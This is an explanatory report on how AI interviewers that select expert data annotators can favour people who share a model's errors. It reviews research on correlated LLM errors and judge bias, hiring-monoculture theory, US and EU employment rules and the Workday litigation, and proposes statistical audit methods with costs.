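They also looked at the test questions that the supervisor answered correctly but the larger model got wrong after training on the true answers. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the larger model answered 42.2 percent of these questions correctly, which they attribute to knowledge the supervisor had and the larger model lacked. A human expert is valuable to a laboratory for the same reason. But these supervisors were small models labelling whole datasets, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be with physicians.

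### Do different models make the same errors?

A vendor can use one company's model to select the people who will train another company's model. Whether this removes the circularity depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer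 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Chance is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Between models, the differences from a human's ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's, so a mistake by the human looks like an error that all the models share.

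Goel and colleagues measured similarity more carefully. In its simplest form, their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent of questions, they exceed the expected agreement by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

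The researchers then had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. After the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

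A judge that believes a wrong answer will accept it from any source, so this result doesn't require the judge to favor related models. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer that it believes is wrong. An AI interviewer has the same problem when it assesses experts who know more than it does.

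These judges graded other models, and people's mistakes may overlap less with a model's. The study also shows only a correlation, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. But the overlap also appears in newer models and across different types of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated rubric grader. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they reasoned at length. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

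### When many buyers share one interviewer

An AI interviewer's errors matter more if several vendors use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) mention a common concern that a shared algorithm could lead every employer to reject the same applicants, but their own theorem is about the quality of the people hired. They proved that two employers can each be right to adopt a more accurate shared screener and still hire worse people overall.

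For example, two vendors each need one cardiologist, and three apply, only one of whom is good. Each vendor's own screening ranks the good one first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. A shared AI interviewer is slightly better, with 65, 20 and 15 percent. If both vendors use the AI, they hire its top two candidates, who include the good cardiologist 85 percent of the time. If each uses its own screening, the vendor that hires first picks the good one 60 percent of the time. When it fails, the other vendor screens the remaining two independently and picks the good one 70 percent of the time. One of the vendors therefore hires the good cardiologist in 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 percent of cases.

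Yet each vendor gains by switching to the AI, whatever the other does. If the two vendors are equally likely to hire first and the other already uses the AI, switching raises a vendor's chance of getting the good cardiologist from 42.25 to 42.5 percent. The second opinion helped the two vendors together more than the AI's extra accuracy does, but neither has a reason to give up that accuracy to keep the second opinion.

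The best data on lockout come from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the company's models recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten. The models recommended rejecting 41.8 percent of applications on average. If ten independent screeners each rejected applicants at that rate, about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. One reason the actual share was higher is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them, much as Mercor reuses interview results.

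Some of the excess would occur with any competent screeners, because weak applicants do badly everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their data with an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 large employers, whose rejections looked independent. But those applications were designed to be equally appealing, so the employers had no weak applicants to agree on. A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants had some prospects. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, each applicant passed at least 52.

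Using different language models would help only partly. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers chose models at random and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen applicants independently and 75 percent if all had used one model.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the complaint about exclusion because, if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left without one but not how many people are. A laboratory that needs 50 cardiologists will get 50 with or without a shared algorithm. Kim and colleagues even found a benefit for applicants in their simulations, since those the shared model favored received several offers and could take the one they liked best. These points answer an objection about fairness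 to applicants, but not the circularity argument, which concerns which people get the work.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They simulated employers choosing from 1,000 candidates based on estimates of quality that each contained random error. Employers who each had their own estimates hired better people than employers who shared one estimate, and employers who shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. A vendor could do the same by averaging the scores of several models, though the benefit shrinks the more the models' errors overlap.

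The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that a shared system may stop exploring. If an interviewer underrates rural doctors, a vendor that follows its scores never sees their feedback or discovers the mistake. With several independent interviewers, at least one would be more likely to let some rural doctors through. In their simulations, a group that pooled all its information and always chose the option that looked best was more likely than separate groups to miss the better of two options.

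Other theoretical work suggests that competition limits the damage. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that employers do much better if they anticipate that their rivals will pursue the same top scorers, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model. Both papers consider how employers and applicants fare, but not the users of the finished model. A vendor that overlooks a good annotator loses a little business, but if all vendors overlook people who would catch a certain kind of error, the harm falls on those users.

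### Replies to the argument

**The interviewer may not be the model in training.** Vendors don't disclose which model they use, so this may often be true. Using a different model weakens the circle in proportion to how much the two models differ. If their leanings have a correlation of 0.5 across many issues, a panel shifted 0.53 standard deviations toward the interviewer's leanings will be shifted about 0.27 toward the trained model's on average. A vendor could try to reduce that shift further by choosing an interviewer whose known errors differ from those of its client's model. The developer's name is a poor guide to this, because models from different developers can share many errors.

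Having people decide the later stages reduces the lean but cannot remove it. Suppose the AI passes 5 percent of candidates and people then choose one in five of those by competence alone. The final acceptance rate is 1 percent, and the panel's agreement with the model rises by about 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 if the AI had made the whole selection. The true figure would be slightly below 0.41 because candidates can reach the shortlist through either competence or agreement, so the most competent people on it agree with the model a little less than the others do.

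The people the AI rejected are the harder problem. Bommasani and colleagues treat a negative recommendation as a rejection because positions in their data drew about 2,400 applications each, too many for anyone to read. They cite earlier research in which employers with fewer applications shortlisted 18 to 31 percent of the people an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. A vendor looking for pediatric cardiologists might therefore find some good candidates by reading the rejected applications, while one hiring a thousand general physicians probably would not.

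**Human interviewers also choose people like themselves.** Goel and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Manuel Bagues and Maria Perez-Villadoniga, who used a randomized natural experiment to examine whether recruiters prefer applicants with skills similar to their own. But different recruiters' biases can partly cancel out, while a single AI interviewer shifts selections in the same direction every time. If 100 recruiters each shifted their own selections by 0.53 standard deviations in unrelated directions, the panel's selections as a whole would typically shift by only about 0.05.

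Recruiters tend to share some biases. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A vendor that went back to human interviewers would get those biases in place of the model's. They are unfair and may lead the vendor to reject good annotators, but there is no particular reason to expect a panel with too few foreign-accented speakers to share a language model's mistakes about kidney disease.

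The most serious reply is that better screening for competence may outweigh the lean. Compare the AI interviewer in the example with human interviewers whose scores correlate 0.42 with competence and not at all with agreement. If both accept 1 percent of candidates, the AI's panel is 0.21 standard deviations more competent (1.33 against 1.12) but leans 0.53 further toward the model, which looks like a poor tradeoff for a laboratory that wants independent evidence. The AI's lead in competence grows when human interviewers cannot see everyone. If they could see only enough candidates to accept one in four, their panel would be 0.53 above the average candidate in competence, and the AI's panel would be ahead by 0.80. Most of that lead comes from interviewing more people rather than from judging each of them better.

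Competence might even cancel the lean. Suppose better experts share fewer of the model's errors, so that competence and agreement have a correlation of −0.4 instead of being unrelated. If the score still gives competence a weight of 0.5 and agreement a weight of 0.2, its correlation with agreement becomes

0.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0

The panel then doesn't lean toward the model, and the score's correlation with competence falls only to 0.42. But this works only if the interviewer can recognize competence in an answer that contradicts its own. If it marks a nephrologist down for giving the correct dose because its own answer is different, the weight of 0.5 no longer applies to the questions on which the laboratory needs help.

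## What employment law requires auditors to check

A vendor has little reason to look for errors that its annotators share with a model unless a client or a law requires it. Employment law requires narrower checks, because legislators wrote its rules on hiring software mainly to protect groups such as women, Black applicants and older workers. Many of the rules also cover only people applying to become employees, but vendors such as Mercor usually take on experts as independent contractors.

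The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rules | Start date | Do they cover contractors? | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 2023 | The text doesn't mention them | Yearly independent audit of pass rates by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| California, civil rights rules | October 2025 | Mostly no | Record keeping; no compulsory audit |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Notice, explanation, a right to opt out with exceptions |
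| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | January 1, 2027, barring a delay in court | No | Notice, explanation, records, human review |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | December 2, 2027 | Yes | Risk management, bias checks, human oversight, stated accuracy |

### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 is the only one of these laws that requires a company to use an independent auditor. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is online. Under the law's definition, which RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes in part, the tool must be a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics, and it must produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgment.

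The city's rules define "substantially assists" narrowly: the score must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or overrule a person's conclusion. An AI interviewer that rejects applicants without human review would probably qualify. If a vendor's recruiters also weigh a résumé and an annotation test, the vendor could argue that its interviewer doesn't qualify. It could also point out that the law protects candidates for "employment", and that annotation is remote work with no office in the city.

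The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require ratios for age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so a company can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

### What an impact ratio of 0.6 proves

Suppose 30 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men pass an AI interview. The pass rates are 3 and 5 percent, and the impact ratio is

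0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6

Guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 generally treat a ratio of pass rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a test disproportionately screens out one group. A ratio of 0.6 is therefore a warning sign. If women and men had the same chance of passing, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2 percent of samples of this size. But the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.38 to 0.94, so the true ratio could be above four-fifths. If 3 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men passed, the ratio would also be 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

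Even a gap too large for chance doesn't show that the interviewer treats women worse. The same totals could arise as follows:

| Specialty | Women who pass | Men who pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pediatrics | 16 of 800 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Surgery | 14 of 200 (7%) | 42 of 600 (7%) |
| Total | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

Within each specialty, women and men pass at the same rate. The overall gap exists because more of the women applied in pediatrics, where fewer people of either sex pass. An auditor would have to compare people applying for the same work and then ask whether the pass mark in pediatrics is reasonable.

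A good ratio can also mislead because of where it is measured. When a tool produces scores instead of pass-or-fail decisions, New York's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but vendors accept far fewer than half of their candidates. In the earlier example, a way of speaking raises scores by a fifth of a standard deviation. If half the candidates speak that way, about 54 percent of them and 46 percent of the others score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. At a pass mark that 5.6 percent of the others reach, 8.2 percent of the favored group pass, and the ratio is 0.68. The required calculation would miss this disparity at the pass mark the vendor uses. If the auditor counts only completed interviews, the calculation also omits people who gave up, who in two of the field experiments were somewhat more likely to be women.

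The bigger problem for the quality of training feedback is that an AI interviewer can get a perfect ratio of 1 in the audit while selecting experts who share its mistakes. Suppose it rejects every nephrologist who contradicts its outdated drug dose, and women and men contradict it equally often. If 50 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men pass, the ratio is 1, but none of the 100 people selected contradicted the outdated dose.

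Federal law has a similar gap, because employers generally have to show that a test is job-related only after someone has shown that it has an adverse impact. A vendor whose test has equal pass rates across demographic groups may therefore never have to produce evidence of criterion validity.

### Colorado and the limits of "employment"

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Legislators repealed it before it took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not require a bias audit. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May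 that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

An AI interviewer easily fits the act's definition of the technology, which includes any system whose scores or rankings affect a decision and are more than a trivial factor in it. A company has to tell applicants about the system beforehand. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the system's role and how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer. Those details might show whether Labelbox's Zara is micro1's software, but they might not reveal which language model it uses.

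Rejected applicants can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must look at the available primary evidence rather than simply defer to the system. For an AI interview, that evidence would presumably include the recording or transcript. Mercor currently refuses to give candidates either one. Applicants have no right to correct a score, and only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

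Most expert annotators would get none of this. The act covers work that "creates or may create an employer-employee relationship", and Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* reads it as excluding decisions about independent contractors. Someone whose contract calls them a contractor may still be an employee, because the act uses the definition in Colorado's wage law, which depends partly on how much control the company has. Mercor tracked some annotators' time to the second and set targets for each task, which would help an annotator argue that they are an employee. A surgeon who grades answers for an hour on Sundays would have a weaker case.

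### California and the European Union

California has two sets of rules, and they treat contractors differently. The first set, from the state's Civil Rights Council, has applied existing anti-discrimination law to automated decisions since October 2025. Companies must keep their records for four years. They don't have to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did, how recently and thoroughly, and how they responded to the results. The underlying law protects contractors mainly against harassment, so it would be little help to a contractor rejected by an interviewer.

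The state privacy agency's rules expressly include "independent contracting opportunities". They apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, and companies already using such software have until January 1, 2027 to comply. People can normally opt out, but a company may refuse if it uses a hiring tool only to assess ability to do the work, provided the tool works for the company's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

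"Works for the company's purpose" is closer to criterion validity than anything in the New York or Colorado laws. A vendor's purpose is presumably to find people who give good feedback. But the rules don't prescribe a test, so a vendor could cite its interviewer's agreement with recruiters, which is only convergent validity, and might never compare scores with anyone's later work.

The EU AI Act puts recruitment software in a high-risk category headed "employment, workers' management and access to self-employment", so software that interviews annotators is covered even if they are called self-employed. The category also includes software that assigns tasks based on people's behavior or monitors their performance, as some vendors' systems do. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports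 that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date as December 2, 2027, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms it.

From then on, a company that develops an AI interviewer will have to manage risks to people's rights, check its data for bias, allow for human oversight, keep logs and state the system's accuracy. Developers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent audit. They also have some freedom to choose how they measure accuracy, and agreement with human interviewers might be acceptable. According to Orrick, the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes checking for bias easier, because an auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them.

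The EU AI Act's reach over vendors abroad is less clear. It applies to foreign companies when they use a system's output in the EU. If a Californian vendor uses an AI system to interview a cardiologist in Munich but makes the decision in San Francisco, it could argue that it used the system's output in California. The act's original transitional rule also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their developers significantly change the design.

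The act's closest provision on circularity covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, which the act calls feedback loops. An AI interviewer that retrained itself on the people it had selected would fall under this rule. But the model that learns from the annotators is usually a separate chatbot, and in that case the provision would not apply.

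### Mobley v. Workday

The main American court case on screening software concerns Workday, which sells employers a platform for handling job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He sued Workday itself, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

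Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the laws he cited did not cover it. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue because employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. That would make Workday their agent, and the laws apply to agents. The judge had tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately built software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it didn't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew, so without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable.

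The court rejected another theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds workers for employers. Mercor, micro1 and Labelbox do find workers, so they might fit that description better than Workday. When micro1 sells its AI interviewer to other companies, its position is closer to Workday's.

Several later rulings also matter to vendors:

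- In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday* (2025) gave preliminary approval for a collective action over age bias. Mobley could then notify other applicants and invite them to join, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains.
- On June 22, 2026, the court allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, a vendor can be directly liable for its own conduct, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The applicants' own location did not matter, which is relevant to Mercor, based in San Francisco.
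- On July 6, the judge refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can bring age claims based on unequal outcomes. This is the latest ruling in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a timeline of the case from that month.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. When CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) summarized the case in late August, the two sides were still arguing over evidence.

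Mobley's surviving claims rest on federal laws that protect employees and people applying to become employees, so the precedent is of limited use to expert annotators who work as contractors. Contractors can usually sue over race discrimination under an 1866 law that covers contracts in general, but they have to prove that the discrimination was intentional, and an impact ratio of 0.6 would not be enough to prove that.

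Federal agencies are also less likely to bring such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory that unequal outcomes can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, but has since deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory, as Mobley has, but they need data that vendors and employers hold.

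### What compulsory audits have produced

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that New York's Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. These figures can't show what share of employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software counts. A company with no published audit may have ignored the law, may not use a tool the law covers, or may have concluded that its recruiters rely on the scores too little for the law to apply. A bad ratio also gives a company a reason to reach that last conclusion.

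In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17, according to RiskTemplate, a compliance website. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city handled complaints inconsistently, seldom looked for violations on its own initiative and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

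Better enforcement would produce more impact ratios. If Mercor published an audit that met the law's minimum, a laboratory would learn the pass rates by sex and by race and ethnicity, but not whether the interviewer favors chatbot prose or people who share its opinions, or whether those who pass give better feedback. Local Law 144 and the California, Colorado and EU rules do not require tests of any of these. Regulators' own audits can expose failures in how companies use hiring software, but Zhao and Wei caution that these audits may omit vendors' names and details of the models.

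Vendors may have bias test results that they don't publish. Workday had tested its tools for bias, and Mobley and the other plaintiffs asked for the data. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge denied the request, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but this did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their testing. A vendor that follows this advice can advertise that it tests its AI interviewer while keeping the results secret.

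The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts say the customers own that data. CDF Labor Law therefore advises employers to negotiate for access to scores and bias tests before they sign with a vendor. A laboratory buying expert feedback could ask for the same terms.

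## Audit methods that vendors and laboratories could adopt

A laboratory that gets access to a vendor's scores and transcripts still has to decide what to test. The US federal guidelines of 1978, which contain the four-fifths rule, also describe how an employer can validate a hiring test by showing that people with higher scores later do the job better, or that the test is a fair sample of the job. The guidelines predate language models, so they don't cover an AI interviewer that scores its own prose higher or that changes when its developer updates it. Researchers who study models as graders have developed tests for some of these problems.

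Six audits would cover most of what a laboratory needs to know. Four use transcripts or written answers and are fairly cheap. The other two require paid annotation work.

### Scoring the same transcript again

A vendor can measure how reliable its scoring model is by scoring the same interviews repeatedly. It picks 200 stored transcripts at random, because choosing only very good and very bad interviews would make the model look more reliable than it is. The vendor then runs each transcript through the model ten times, with the prompt and settings it uses for real candidates. Finally, it calculates the intraclass correlation and counts how many of the people who pass on one run also pass on the next.

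The second figure matters because chance can still affect who passes even when scores correlate well. The most reliable model in the *Scale Collapse* audit, GPT-5.4-pro, reached a correlation of 0.85. At that level, if scores follow a bell curve and a vendor accepts the top 5.6 percent, only about 57 percent of the people who pass would pass a second scoring.

*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* proposes five minimum standards for AI interviewers: an intraclass correlation of at least 0.75, a correlation of at least 0.60 with human ratings, and standards for the spread of ratings across the scale, agreement between models, and consistency across types of question. The standards need some correction before a vendor adopts them. The paper says GPT-5.4-mini meets four of the five, but it reports a reliability of 0.34 for that model. The standard on question types is also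 doubtful, because a model can meet it by giving nearly every answer the same rating, as GPT-5.4-mini did.

Audits like this cost little. A half-hour interview and its rubric come to about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for when someone uses their models. At $5 per million tokens, 2,000 runs would cost $80.

Repeat scoring can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays, with at least three runs per essay. Averaging a model's runs made its scores steadier but no more accurate. Repeat scoring also misses variation in the interview itself. A candidate who took the interview again would get different questions, and a vendor can measure how much that affects scores only by interviewing some people twice. Mercor already has scores from retakes, though people who choose a retake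 may have practiced or had a bad first attempt.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

Matched answers test for a preference leak. The procedure has four steps:

1. Specialists write good and mediocre answers to 100 interview questions in their field.
2. For each answer, they prepare a second version that differs in one respect. It might be more polished, come from a particular chatbot or take the other side of a disputed question.
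3. Two other specialists, who don't know what the audit is for, check whether both versions deserve the same score. The auditor drops any pair that fails this check.
4. The AI interviewer scores every version separately, several times.

The main statistic is the average difference within pairs, d, with a 95 percent interval of

d ± 1.96 s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. If polished versions score 2 points higher on average, s is 8 and 100 pairs survive the check, the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The auditor should also count the pairs in which one version passes and the other fails. For a disputed question, the auditor first records which side the interviewing model takes, then compares the scores of answers that agree and disagree with it.

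Vendors can't assume that one model's results apply to another. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), four models rated conversations with simulated help-seekers, including some they had conducted themselves. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Medium rated their own slightly higher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was neutral, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated its own lower.

It is hard to reword answers while keeping their content equal. In Alsayed's final test, an AI-assisted check accepted only 46 of the 72 sets of reworded answers as equivalent. In an earlier round, 27 sets passed the check and had the same reference verdict for all three wordings. The scores-only method gave all three wordings the same decision in 23 of those sets, but treated equivalent answers differently in the other four.

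The auditor needs some pairs in which one answer is clearly better, because an interviewer could show no preference simply by giving everyone 70 out of 100. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes such a test for résumés, using pairs in which one candidate was known to be better qualified. Many of the models could not consistently pick that candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose.

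At $100 an hour, half an hour of writing per question and ten minutes of checking by each specialist would cost about $8,300. The audit can detect only the preferences someone thought to test. Using written answers also leaves out the effects of accents, pauses and the follow-up questions a candidate happens to get.

### Rescoring with other developers' models

A vendor can show how much a result depends on its choice of model by having AI interviewers built on models from four other developers score 500 transcripts with the same rubric. The auditor then counts the decisions that change between pass and fail.

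The auditor should count flipped decisions twice, first with the vendor's usual pass mark and then with each model's mark set so that every model passes the same share of candidates. In the first count, many decisions will flip because some models score more harshly than others. Sunkavalli's models all had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, workers rated most of the sampled responses acceptable in 68.7 percent of occupations, while Claude Opus did so in 0.3 percent. The flips that remain in the second count reflect disagreement about which candidates are better.

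Two versions of the intraclass correlation separate the same problems, as *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) explains. In simplified form, they are

consistency = C / (C + E)

agreement = C / (C + M + E)

C is the variance due to real differences between candidates, M is the variance due to some models scoring more harshly than others, and E is the remaining variance. If C is 100, M is 75 and E is 25, consistency is 0.80 and agreement is 0.50. A vendor that ranks its candidates mainly needs consistency, while one with a fixed pass mark needs both consistency and agreement.

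The same method can check an update to a single model. In Sunkavalli's study, all five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A developer also withdrew one model partway through the study. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would have revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Sunkavalli also used essays with human scores to correct for how harshly each model scored. In the worst case, this cut the share of essays that a model wrongly failed from 56 to 10 percent. Interviews vary more than school essays on a set topic, so a vendor might need a larger fixed set.

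Running the models would cost about as much as repeat scoring, although adapting the software takes staff time. A flipped decision doesn't show which model was right. If every model relies on the same outdated drug dose, none will flip the decision to reject a nephrologist who gives the correct one.

### Blind rescoring by experts

The vendor needs two human specialists to score each transcript from the flipped cases and from a random sample of the others. They use the same rubric and don't know the AI's score, whether the candidate passed or what the other specialist thought. The auditor reports the correlation between the specialists' average score and the AI's score, the correlation between the two specialists' scores, and how often the AI wrongly passed or rejected someone by the specialists' standard.

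An audit has to sample rejected candidates as well as accepted ones, because reviewing only accepted candidates would miss everyone who was wrongly rejected. Suppose a vendor has interviewed 10,000 people and accepted 560. Expert reviewers read 50 accepted transcripts and 150 rejected ones, and conclude that 15 of the rejected candidates, or 10 percent, should have passed. If the same rate holds for all 9,440 rejections, the vendor wrongly rejected about 944 people, more than it accepted. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 580 to 1,500.

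If two experts each read all 200 transcripts at 20 minutes apiece, the work would take 133 hours in total and cost about $13,000 at $100 an hour. As a precedent, Aka and colleagues had an outside developer check 60 micro1 transcripts for whether the candidate had any proficiency at all, though a vendor would need finer judgments than that.

Human ratings are a better standard for checking an AI's judgments of factual accuracy than its predictions of how well a candidate will work. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (Kreiter, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018) notes that nobody had systematically presented evidence that human judgment improves medical school admissions decisions, although medical educators appear to believe it does. An expert can recognize a wrong dose in a transcript, but may be no better than the AI at predicting who will grade chatbot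 answers carefully. Both also see only the answers to questions the AI chose.

### Paid trials for rejected candidates

The most direct way to measure criterion validity is to let some rejected candidates do the work. The vendor draws people at random from everyone who completed the interview and offers each the same paid trial, such as five hours of grading chatbot answers in their own specialty. It should make the offer before telling anyone their result. Outside experts grade the work without seeing the interview scores, and the auditor calculates the correlation between the scores and the grades. The trial feedback stays out of the training data until the experts have approved it.

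The number of people needed depends on the correlation, r, that the vendor wants to be able to detect. A standard approximation is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation. For r = 0.2, z is 0.203, which gives the sample of about 194 people mentioned earlier. At micro1's ratio of hires to interviews, about 11 of them would have passed anyway, and the other 183 would have scored below the pass mark.

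An audit needs far fewer participants if it includes rejected candidates. Among people hired from the top 5.6 percent, range restriction would shrink a correlation of 0.2 to less than 0.08, and a vendor would need more than 1,300 hires to detect it. If the interview predicts as well as the average structured interview in ordinary hiring, with a correlation of 0.42, a random sample of 43 candidates is enough.

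Paying 194 people $100 an hour for five hours costs $97,000. Having two experts each spend an hour and a half on every person's work adds $58,000, for a total of about $155,000.

A smaller vendor that can afford 40 people shouldn't try to estimate the correlation. If it found 0.2, the 95 percent interval would run from −0.12 to 0.48, which includes both a useless interview and an excellent one. It has better options:

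- It can compare people from the top and bottom tenths of the ranking. If the true correlation is 0.2, about 65 people in total give the same 80 percent chance of detecting a difference. This shows whether the score means anything, but not whether the pass mark is in the right place.
- It can try 30 randomly chosen rejected candidates and count how many meet the standard for paid work. If none do, the true share is probably below 10 percent. If nine do, it is probably between 17 and 48 percent, and the vendor is turning away a lot of usable experts.
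- It can run the same trial as other small vendors that use the same interviewer and combine the results.

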